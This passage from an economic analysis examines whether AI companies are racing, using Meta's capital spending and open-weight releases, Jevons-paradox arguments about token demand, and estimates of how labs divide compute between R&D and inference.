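Permits are public and precisely dated, but they can be misleading. In November 2026 Texas approved 2,582 MW of gas engines for Stargate's Shackelford campus, replacing an earlier permit for 709 MW. The first permit had covered less than half of what the campus needed, according to Thomas (2026) in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's ... Gas Power Plant*, so the increase does not show a sudden expansion. Texas had also just ended a two-month pause in approvals, so the new permit's date partly reflects the regulator's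 schedule. The application date would be a better guide to when the developer made its decision.

Satellite images can confirm that construction has started, but they are less reliable for judging whether a building is in use. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Abilene was running at 0.6 GW, including cooling, then halved the figure five days later because of a post by Oracle (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). Company announcements are even less reliable guides to when data centers will open. SynMax, which sells data on construction projects, counted nearly 600 data centers, with over 30 GW of capacity, that developers had said would open in 2026. It now expects about 200 to open that year, totaling around 10 GW.

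Project records would also help with cases like Microsoft's. When a lease passes from Microsoft to Meta, Microsoft looks more cautious and Meta more ambitious in their company accounts. A researcher following the site would see that its computing power had not changed.

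## Meta, which released Llama openly and kept raising its spending

Meta took over some of the American data center space that Microsoft gave up in early 2025. It was also the leading Western developer of open-weight models at the time, so its spending is a direct test of whether giving models away removes a company's own reason to race. Meta's capital spending rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and the company forecasts up to $145 billion for 2026.

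### Why Meta gave Llama away

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, argued for open release in a letter that accompanied Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and did not depend on selling access to its models. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* quotes him as writing that releasing Llama therefore "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research". He also said that Meta must "always have access to the best technology" and avoid locking itself in to a competitor's model, as quoted by the technology writer Siegler.

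Zuckerberg expected open release to save money too. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), he compared Llama to Open Compute, a project through which Meta had shared its data center hardware designs. Meta had not been the first to build such systems, so keeping its designs secret would have gained it little. Once it shared them, other companies adopted and improved them, suppliers standardized on them, and prices fell for everyone. He thought chipmakers and software platforms would optimize their products for Llama in the same way.

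He gave no estimate of the savings, but saving even 1 percent of a $60 billion budget would free $600 million, more than three times the estimated computing cost of training Llama 3.1 405B.

jessicata's argument that free models make a better closed one less profitable doesn't apply to this reasoning, because Meta mostly used its models in its own products. Meta still wanted its models to be good. Zuckerberg told investors that the goal for Llama 3 had been to make open models competitive with closed ones, and the goal for Llama 4 was to lead.

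### Spending and guidance from 2024 to 2026

The table lists Meta's capex and guidance, in billions of dollars, alongside other events of the time. The 2024 total is the sum of the nine-month figures in Meta (2025) and the fourth quarter's $14.8 billion. The 2025 total comes from Business Today's *Meta sees 2026 capex surging up to $135 billion* (2026).

| Date | Year covered | Capex | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
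| Actual | 2024 | 39.2 | Llama 3.1 (July) |
| 24 January 2025 | 2025 | 60–65 | R1, four days earlier |
| April 2025 | 2025 | 64–72 | Llama 4, earlier that month |
| July 2025 | 2025 | 66–72 | Scale AI deal and superintelligence lab (June) |
| October 2025 | 2025 | 70–72 | Letter making open release conditional (July) |
| Actual | 2025 | 72.2 | |
| January 2026 | 2026 | 115–135 | |
| July 2026 | 2026 | 130–145 | First closed Muse model (April), Kimi K3 (July) |
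| October 2026 | 2026 | 135–145 | Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open |

Most of the growth in Meta's 2025 spending was already in the January plan. The plan's midpoint of $62.5 billion was $23 billion above 2024 spending, and Meta ended up spending about $10 billion more than the midpoint. The plan included almost a gigawatt of new capacity in 2025 and a data center of at least 2 GW. Meta could not have drawn up that plan in the four days after R1's release. The later $10 billion could partly be a reaction to R1, but also to Llama 4's reception, hardware prices and growing use of Meta's own products.

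The larger jump came in 2026. In October 2025, Meta said it needed more computing than it had expected a quarter earlier, and that it would build its own data centers and rent from cloud providers. Capex leaves out most rented computing and some of what Meta finances off its balance sheet, so the table understates the expansion.

### What Zuckerberg said about DeepSeek

Meta held its earnings call on 29 January 2025, two days after the sell-off in chip shares. When an analyst asked how DeepSeek would affect Meta's investment, Zuckerberg said it was "probably too early to really have a strong opinion". He noted AI developers had already expected pretraining to take a smaller share of their computing, because newer models could give better answers by doing more work at inference. Serving Meta's billions of users would also be expensive, however cheaply it trained a model.

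He then said that heavy investment in infrastructure would be "a strategic advantage over time", though he acknowledged that Meta might later learn otherwise. He reasoned that a company with a strong business could pay for more computing per answer than its rivals could. He also hoped to use some of DeepSeek's technical advances in Meta's systems.

Zuckerberg had announced the $60–65 billion plan only five days earlier, and a sudden change would have alarmed investors. The reason he gave for keeping it is still informative. R1 was mainly news about costs, whereas he was planning for more users and more computing per answer.

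R1 seems to have affected Zuckerberg's view of open release more than his view of spending. He predicted that one open-source standard would emerge globally, and said it was important for America that the standard be American. He said the news from China had, if anything, strengthened his conviction that Meta was right to focus on open source.

By October 2025, Zuckerberg was arguing for building capacity before Meta needed it. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived early, Meta would be ready. If it took longer, Meta could use the spare computing to improve its advertising and social media products, and at worst it could pause building until it needed more capacity. Part of this argument works without a rival, since a monopolist might also want spare capacity if a shortage would hurt it more than a surplus. But being unprepared for superintelligence is much worse if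 somebody else is prepared, so competition probably makes the argument more persuasive.

The fallback is also a reason to doubt that a cheap open model would change Meta's plans much. Even if each task needed less computing, Meta would still see a use for its data centers as long as it believes its other products can absorb any surplus.

### Llama 4 and the superintelligence lab

Llama 4 did not take the lead. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the Llama family's reception as middling among users and in independent rankings.

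In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. It combined its AI teams into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and spent billions of dollars recruiting researchers. Zuckerberg told employees he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way", according to a copy of the message published as *Mark Zuckerberg's memo explaining what Alexandr Wang will be running at Meta*.

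This episode is better evidence of racing than the capex figures, because Meta paid for people and expertise it wanted quickly in order to lead. Almost none of this spending appears in capex. The researchers' pay counts as an operating expense, and purchases of stakes in unlisted companies have their own line in Meta's cash-flow statement. That line rose from $10 million in the first nine months of 2024 to $18.3 billion in the same months of 2025.

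### The retreat from open release and partial return

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta may also have had a commercial reason to hold back. Closed models give companies more control over how they make money from their products, according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*. If Meta sells access to its models, the central premise of the 2024 letter no longer fully holds.

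The new lab released its first public model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 with closed weights, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include open models. Some Muse models are now open, but not all.

| Model | Launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open; 30 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By August 2026 | Open since 15 October 2026; 816 billion parameters |
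| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed |

The open version of Spark 1.2 is called Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Anyone can download it, but its "limited commercial terms" let many, not all, developers use it for free (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta also gave it extra safety training before release.

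Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market when the company promised in August to open it. Three days before Meta opened it as Spark Open, the company released a better model, Muse Wonder. Meta apparently kept Wonder's weights closed, since it called Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. This sequence fits Habibi's finding that companies tend to open models that give away little of their lead.

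Zuckerberg's public case for openness had also changed. In 2024 he stressed costs and independence from competitors. In August 2026 he argued in *The Future is for Everyone* that wide access to superintelligence would stop a few institutions from controlling it, and called a balance of power "the foundation of safety". That is hard to reconcile with keeping Wonder closed, unless he thinks access to Meta's products is enough or that the most capable models are too dangerous to release.

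### Racing while releasing models

Meta still wanted to race even though it gave its models away. In January 2025, when Llama was its main model family, Zuckerberg told investors that the first company to build an AI engineer would have "a meaningful advantage" in using it for AI research. He also expected the first assistant to reach a very large audience to gain a lasting lead. Publishing Llama's weights did not remove either advantage, because downloading the model did not give competitors Meta's billions of users or the computing power it used for its own research.

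Meta's example is enough to refute a claim about all companies, but not the weaker claim that openness reduces the motive to race, because Meta might have spent even more if it had kept Llama closed. The timing slightly supports this weaker claim, since Meta's biggest increase in planned spending, for 2026, came after Zuckerberg had made open release conditional.

But other large companies also planned big increases for 2026. Based on midpoints and the totals for the four largest spenders, Meta's capex will rise by about 94% this year and the other three companies' by about 75%. If Meta had only matched their growth rate, it would be spending about $126 billion instead of $140 billion. The difference of roughly $14 billion could be due to causes particular to Meta, such as the new lab or the change in release policy. This estimate is very rough because the companies define capex differently,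 but it suggests that most of Meta's increase had causes the companies shared.

Meta's history is even weaker evidence of how Llama affected other developers. Free Llama models may have slowed OpenAI by limiting what it could charge, or sped it up by putting another capable company close behind it. Meta's budget could have been the same in either case. Determining which effect Llama had would require evidence about OpenAI's decisions, including how they would have differed without Llama.

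Meta is also an unusual company to generalize from. A lab that depends on subscriptions and API fees would lose much of its income by giving away its best model, and might then be unable to race.

### Open rivals and closed ones

Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek and other open developers embarrassed Meta into spending more. R1 competed directly with Llama, and Meta overhauled its AI teams five months later. Llama 4's reception also depended on the available alternatives, which by April 2025 included R1.

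However, most of the evidence about whom Meta was trying to catch points to closed labs. According to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*, Meta's executives had become obsessed with beating OpenAI's GPT-4 while developing Llama 3, well before R1. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the rivals Meta had struggled to keep up with. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, reports that when Meta launched Wonder, it also compared the stronger version with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two of Anthropic's Claude models. The stronger version of Wonder scored 56 on a composite index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

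Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg calling Wonder "our first frontier model" when it announced its October results. By his description, Meta was behind the frontier for the whole Llama period. This makes catching up with the leaders a more natural motive for its spending than defending a position among open developers.

Chinese open models seem to have influenced what Meta released more than what it spent. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported in August that Chinese startups led in open weights, with Kimi K3 among the models rivaling top American systems. Zuckerberg wanted American open models to be the best in the world. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) thought the renewed push might be an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg was also asking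 Washington for looser rules on things like distillation, so he had a political reason to emphasize the Chinese threat. Meta's capex guidance barely changed in the quarter after K3.

### Advertising as an explanation

Meta would have had strong commercial reasons to invest even without rivals. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said in January 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to the core business of social media and advertising. A new system called Andromeda let Meta use models 10,000 times more complex to pick a few thousand candidate ads from tens of millions, and raised the quality of the ads people saw by 8% on the objectives Meta tested. Sales through one set of automated advertising tools had reached an annual rate of $20 billion and were growing 70% a year. By the third quarter of 2025, Meta's advertising revenue was 26% higher than a year before.

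Advertising explains the 2025 budget better than it explains the growth since then. The table compares third-quarter figures for three years, in billions of dollars. It uses Meta's results and the 2026 figures in Gerut (2026), *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

| Third quarter | Revenue | Capex | Capex as a share of revenue | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40.6 | 9.2 | 23% | 15.5 |
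| 2025 | 51.2 | 19.4 | 38% | 10.6 |
| 2026 | 64.6 | 34.9 | 54% | −2.1 |

Over two years, Meta's quarterly revenue rose by $24 billion and its quarterly capex by nearly $26 billion. Meta is now spending far ahead of its advertising growth. The investment could still be profitable, since Meta expects its servers to last about five and a half years and would earn most of the return later. In January 2026, Meta attributed that year's increase in spending to its superintelligence lab as well as its core business.

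Meta may still have been racing, with its advertising business paying for it. Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta planned to fund its infrastructure by using AI to increase revenue. Falling model prices do little to reduce advertising revenue, so Meta could keep investing when a lab that depended on model sales might have had to stop.

Meta's accounts do not show how much of its capex serves each purpose. They divide the company into its apps and its virtual-reality business and give no separate figure for the superintelligence lab. Li warned that even an internal split would be imprecise, because Meta can move chips bought for generative AI to ranking posts and ads.

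## Cheaper inference and the Jevons paradox

After R1, technology executives argued that cheaper AI would increase demand for computing, an idea that goes back to William Stanley Jevons's *The Coal Question* (1865). If they are right, customer demand could explain much of the spending since January 2025 without a race.

### Jevons's argument and Nadella's post

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons explained why Britain burned more coal after inventions such as James Watt's steam engine got far more work out of each ton. Cheap steam power had made coal worth using for many new purposes. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) quotes Jevons calling it "a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically means using less.

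Microsoft's Satya Nadella invoked the paradox on 27 January 2025, the day chip shares sold off. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, in a post that Fortune (2025) reported. He predicted that as AI became more efficient and accessible, its use would soar and it would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of". Analysts at Bank of America made a similar argument the next day, expecting companies to adopt AI faster as it became smarter and cheaper.

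Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) called his post "a happy spin". He may still be right, but the paradox holds only under a particular condition.

### When a lower price raises total spending

The condition concerns the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If ε is the same at every price, the quantity q that people buy at price p is:

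q = A × p^(−ε)

Here A stands for everything except price that affects demand, such as how useful the product is. Total spending is price times quantity:

p × q = A × p^(1−ε)

If ε is greater than 1, the exponent is negative, so spending rises as the price falls. If ε is less than 1, people buy more but spend less in total. If ε is exactly 1, spending stays the same.

Suppose the price of a million tokens falls by 90%, from $10 to $1. The table shows what happens at different elasticities if nothing else changes.

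| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | Falls 68% |
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | Falls 50% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | No change |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as many | Rises 26% |
| 2 | 100 times as many | Rises tenfold |

Jevons was interested in how much coal was burned, and the equivalent for AI is how much chip time is used. If the price of inference falls because of greater efficiency, chip time rises only if total spending rises. For example, when better software cuts the chip time per token by 90% and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, total chip time changes by the same factor as total spending.

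When a price cut comes out of the seller's profit rather than from greater efficiency, each token still needs as much chip time as before, so any extra use increases demand for chips, even at an elasticity of 0.5. If Epoch AI is right that most of the gap between R1's price and o1's came from OpenAI's markup, R1's low price could have increased demand for chips even if the Jevons condition did not hold.

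### Token use since R1

Taboga estimates how many tokens customers processed each week through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The figures in the table are in trillions of tokens. The four American labs are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from the four labs | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
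| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total use grew about 109-fold in eighteen months, so spending would have fallen only if the average price had dropped by more than about 99%. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid fell by only about 17% a year between early 2024 and October 2026. At that rate, the price would have fallen 24% in eighteen months, and spending would have risen roughly eightyfold.

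Use of the four labs' closed models on OpenRouter grew about 39 times, even as their share of total use fell sharply. The labs' revenue from OpenRouter would have fallen only if their average price had dropped by more than 97%. Open models didn't shrink the labs' business there, although it might have grown faster without them.

The timing doesn't suggest that R1 caused the boom. The four labs' share barely changed in the year after R1 and then fell sharply in the first half of 2026. OpenRouter's total traffic grew about 44-fold in the eleven months before R1, from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024, and 14-fold in the year after, so these figures show no acceleration. The slowdown isn't evidence that R1 reduced demand, because a small new marketplace can easily grow faster than an established one.

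OpenRouter is also not typical of the AI market. Its customers are mainly software developers who want to switch models easily, and about half of the tokens it classifies are for programming. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and large companies that negotiate their own contracts. Revenue from its paid models grew between ten- and thirtyfold a year, while OpenAI's total revenue roughly tripled each year and Anthropic's grew about 4.5-fold.

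A single popular product can shift market shares on OpenRouter. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that open models' share of its tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August. By December it was back to 25%, largely because developers had taken up closed models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1. The four labs' 23% share in July 2026 is therefore weak evidence of their share of all AI use.

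### How strongly demand responds to price

Researchers have tried to measure the elasticity directly, with results on both sides of 1.

| Study | Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Cheap and expensive models | 0.05–0.07 |
| *Economic Depreciation* | Cheap and expensive models of similar capability | About 0.7 |
| *Economic Depreciation* | The same model before and after a price change | About 0.9 |
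| *Economic Depreciation* | Elasticity implied by developers' profit margins | 1.4–1.9 |
| Demirer and colleagues | The same open model at different hosting companies | About 1.1 |

The lowest figures come from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, which found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But expensive models tend to be better, and people use them heavily for that reason, so this comparison makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

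Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing companies that host identical open models at different prices. Their preferred elasticity estimate is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could be somewhat below 1. Even if the estimate is exactly right, the Jevons condition may not hold for the whole market, because a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts of the same model. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. The elasticity for all AI use must therefore be lower than the figure for one host, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that cheaper tokens probably don't raise total spending in the short run.

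The study leaves open the possibility of a long-run effect. A company that sees prices fall this month may need a year to redesign its products around AI, and the study's daily data would miss that. The long-run effect matters for capital spending because companies build data centers for demand several years away.

*Economic Depreciation* also tested whether the prices of models that had been much more expensive than DeepSeek's fell in response to R1 in the eight weeks from 20 January 2025. Their list prices barely moved, and the method gave similar results for other eight-week periods when nothing comparable had happened. The estimate of 0.7 is therefore only a comparison between models. It is also probably too low, since a profit-seeking developer facing an elasticity below 1 would be expected to raise its prices to earn more.

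AI became cheaper mainly because developers released new models that offered more for the money, while the list prices of existing models stayed stable. R1 gave customers a cheap alternative, but it doesn't seem to have started a price war among the models already on sale.

### More use at any price

A fall in price moves customers along a demand curve, which shows how much they would buy at each price. Other factors shift the whole curve by changing A in the formula. If models become good enough to do a new kind of work, people will use more tokens even at the old price, and this growth can look exactly like the Jevons paradox.

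Suppose the price of tokens halves and the elasticity is 0.5. Use rises by 41% and spending falls by 29%. Now suppose that in the same year programmers also adopt AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, and this raises token use tenfold at any given price. Use is then 14 times as high as before, and spending is seven times as high. The price cut alone would have reduced spending, but someone who saw only the totals might conclude that it had raised it.

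Something like this has happened on OpenRouter. If the falling average price explained all of the 109-fold growth in Taboga's figures, the elasticity would have to be about 17, far above any of the estimates. But customers kept moving to better models, so the average price fell much less than the price of a given level of capability. *Economic Depreciation* puts the fall in the price of a given level of capability at 71% a year, or about 84% over eighteen months. A fall of that size would multiply use by about eight at an elasticity of 1.1 and by 41 at an elasticity of 2, well short of 109. The rest must come from other causes, such as agents, new applications and developers new to OpenRouter.

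Taboga writes that cheaper tokens raised the volume people used and that reasoning and agentic work raised the number of tokens needed for each task, yet he calls the result "Jevons paradox in practice". His figures support the weaker claim that efficiency gains did not stop total use from growing. *State of AI* has a similar problem when it finds "some evidence" of the paradox because people used far more tokens once some models became very cheap. A lower price increases use at any elasticity above zero, but the paradox also requires total resource use to rise.

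The two effects are hard to separate completely. An agent that reads millions of tokens to fix a software bug would have been too expensive for most customers at 2023 prices. Lower prices helped make agents practical, so some of what looks like a shift in demand may be a delayed response to price. Supporters of the Jevons reading could reasonably count this demand as a price effect, though studies of short-run elasticity would miss it.

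Open models can also save their users money. Taboga reports that the startup Lindy moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, apparently saving several million dollars. He cites an estimate that wider use of open models could be worth about $25 billion a year to the world economy. If customers like Lindy don't find new uses for AI, their total spending on it falls.

The Kent Clark Center doubted in 2025 that demand would rise enough to make up for lower prices. Total spending on AI has kept growing so far, though lower prices may not be the reason. The Center also worried that technology companies' share prices depended on something like monopoly profits, which DeepSeek threatened by making the market more competitive. This concern holds even if use soars, because customers could run far more AI while sellers earn too little on each token to pay for their data centers.

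### Chip sales and customers' spending

Nvidia's revenue is a better guide to demand for computing than OpenRouter, because Nvidia supplies most of the industry. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier and 2.6 times as much as in the quarter after R1's release. About 93% came from data centers. The company expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

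These sales don't establish the Jevons paradox, because Nvidia's customers buy chips for training as well as for inference. Jevons's argument is also about the quantity of a resource, while revenue depends on price too, and Nvidia, with a gross margin of nearly 75%, has a lot of control over what it charges.

Customers' current spending on AI is also too small to explain the chip sales alone. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Nvidia now takes in more than that in one quarter. The comparison is rough, since chips last for years and companies such as Meta also use them to choose ads. But it suggests that buyers are mostly building for research or for demand they expect later. Both motives could be consistent with racing, and the number of tokens customers use today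 doesn't establish either.

### Amodei's argument about reinvestment

Nadella argued that customers buy more AI when it gets cheaper, while Amodei argued that developers put efficiency savings into smarter models.

Amodei's essay illustrates this with models that cost $1 million, $10 million and $100 million to train and solve 20%, 40% and 60% of important coding tasks, respectively. If training became four times as efficient, roughly a year's improvement by his estimate, a developer could reach 60% for $25 million, or still spend $100 million and reach about 72% if the pattern continued. Amodei thought companies would choose the smarter model and typically end up spending more, "limited only by the company's financial resources".

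On this curve, efficiency alone gives a developer no reason to increase its budget. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points both before and after the improvement, so the last million dollars buys as much progress as before. If every point is worth the same, the best budget stays at $100 million, which corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1. Spending rises only if later points are worth more than earlier ones. Amodei thinks they are, and compares a tenfold increase in spending to the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD.

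The two arguments have different implications for racing. When a company buys chips to answer more customer questions, its next model doesn't arrive any sooner, except to the extent that the extra revenue pays for research. Rising demand could therefore fill every new data center without directly making models more capable. Reinvested savings, by contrast, go directly into improving models.

A developer without rivals might also reinvest the savings, but competition adds a reason to do so. If an efficiency gain becomes public and every other developer uses it to go from 60% to 72%, a developer that keeps the savings and stays at 60% will lose customers, even though its model is no worse than before. Reinvestment counts as racing to the extent that the developer does it for fear of being overtaken.

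Open release could strengthen this pressure by spreading efficiency gains quickly. Amodei expected American labs to apply any of DeepSeek's published methods that were new to them to training runs costing billions of dollars. They would spend as much as they had planned and get better models. R1 could then have accelerated AI development without increasing capital spending, and company accounts would not show the acceleration.

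Developers are under strong pressure to keep improving their models, at least where customers can switch easily. *Economic Depreciation* found that a typical frontier model on OpenRouter lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of the share that such models lost over their first year. In the paper's model of the market, a leading developer that stopped releasing new models while everyone else continued would lose about 87% of its share in a year.

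The same model gives a rough estimate of how much of this pressure comes from open models. If all closed developers stopped improving while the open alternative kept advancing at the frontier's usual pace, each closed developer would still lose about 41% of its share in a year, which is about a quarter of the total pressure on the model's logarithmic scale. This estimate could be too low because it represents the open alternative with a mixture of free services and small models, and leaves out paid versions of major open models such as DeepSeek's. It could also be too high because it assumes that open models would advance just as fast without closed ones to learn from.

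## How frontier compute is divided between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

A developer under pressure to improve its models can use only the chips that its customers don't need. An extra $1 billion of chips could go into a larger training run, more experiments or serving more customers, but only the first two directly make models more capable. Because the same chips can do all three, racing in Gan's model depends on the share used for research, not on capital spending.

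### The largest training runs

Researchers usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens. The formula that Epoch AI applied to DeepSeek-V3 gives almost 4 × 10²⁵ operations for this run, about 11 times V3's total.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was larger still. Partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Values near the middle of these ranges give:

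65,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours ≈ 187 million chip hours

At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $370 million. If the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed, it took about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The ends of Epoch AI's ranges give a range of 0.9 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Model | Release | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1–5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | about 4 × 10²⁵ |
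| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | fewer than GPT-4.5 |

The figures for GPT-4o and Grok 4 are also Epoch AI's estimates.

GPT-5 broke OpenAI's upward trend in training compute. Epoch AI thinks that scaling up further would have taken more time and compute, and that OpenAI probably decided against it because of strong market pressure. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development (R&D) compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI was probably hurrying in 2025, though someone who tracked only the size of its training runs would have thought it was easing off. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had worked out how to scale up the later stages of training productively.

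### Reinforcement learning and the cost of reasoning

Reinforcement learning on reasoning works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code with tests. The model has to generate several attempts at each problem, as R1-Zero did, so much of the training compute goes into inference.

This kind of training also increases the computing needed to run the finished model. Longer reasoning often leads to more correct answers, so the model tends to reason at greater length before answering, including for customers. A 500-token answer that follows 4,500 tokens of reasoning takes roughly ten times as much computing as the answer alone.

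The first reasoning models used little compute for RL compared with pretraining. For OpenAI's early o-series models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. The training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 cost about 5% as much as training V3. Developers then scaled RL up quickly. OpenAI said that o3 took about ten times the training compute of o1. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4's reasoning with RL "at pretraining scale" on its 200,000-chip cluster. These are the companies' own descriptions, but they suggest that RL grew from a small addition to a large part of the training budget in less than a year.

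Counting operations understates the shift from pretraining to RL. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips reach 15–35% of their rated speed in pretraining but much less in RL. If the rates were 20% and 10%, a lab that moved half of a fixed training budget from pretraining to RL would perform a quarter fewer operations for the same money, and its training run would appear to have shrunk.

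### How the labs divide their compute

The most detailed breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI's accounts showed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. The figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. They also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

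Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's total cloud bill for 2025 at $16.3 billion, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the split between R&D and inference as roughly even. The table adds Epoch AI's figures for three other developers, in billions of dollars.

| | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 74% |
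| OpenAI, 2025 | about 8 | about 8 | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 0.142 | 0.038 | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 0.183 | 0.009 | 95% |

These R&D shares are slightly higher than the research share in Gan's sense, because R&D compute includes safety research.

The R&D share of OpenAI's compute spending fell by about a third in a year, even though its spending on R&D compute rose by about 60%. The share may have fallen less than the table suggests. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's 2025 R&D expenses included $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft and that OpenAI's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. If both amounts were entirely for compute, the R&D share was about 59%.

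A high R&D share of compute spending is not good evidence of racing on its own. Z.ai put 95% of its compute spending into R&D, but its revenue in that half-year was only $27 million, so it had few customers to serve. With more customers, its R&D share would have fallen even if its research had continued at the same pace.

AI companies spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Halving the cost of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 would therefore have cut its R&D compute spending by about 5%, if its other spending had stayed the same.

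### The 2026 filings

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026) but has since postponed it, and the filing is not public. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites press reports that the company had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter. Its costs were therefore about $23.5 billion, but that total includes salaries and stock-based pay as well as compute.

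Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference. If everything else goes to R&D, R&D's share of compute spending is 72%. But the inference projection may be too low. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion this year, and Sacra puts its gross margin (the part of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) at 33%. At that margin, serving customers would cost about $23 billion, leaving 53% for R&D. On either estimate, R&D's share has at least stopped falling, and spending on R&D compute has risen from about $8 billion to between $27 billion and $36 billion. If OpenAI spends what it has committed, that increase is much stronger evidence of an intense research effort than its total spending.

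Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue rose from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion. If the 40% gross margin that Epoch AI uses for 2025 still applied, serving customers would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill, so the margin must have improved. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what different margins would imply if compute were the only cost of serving customers.

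| | Assumed gross margin | Serving customers | Left for R&D | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 40% | 0.7 | 1.6 | 70% |
| First half of 2026 | 60% | 6.5 | 2.4 | 27% |
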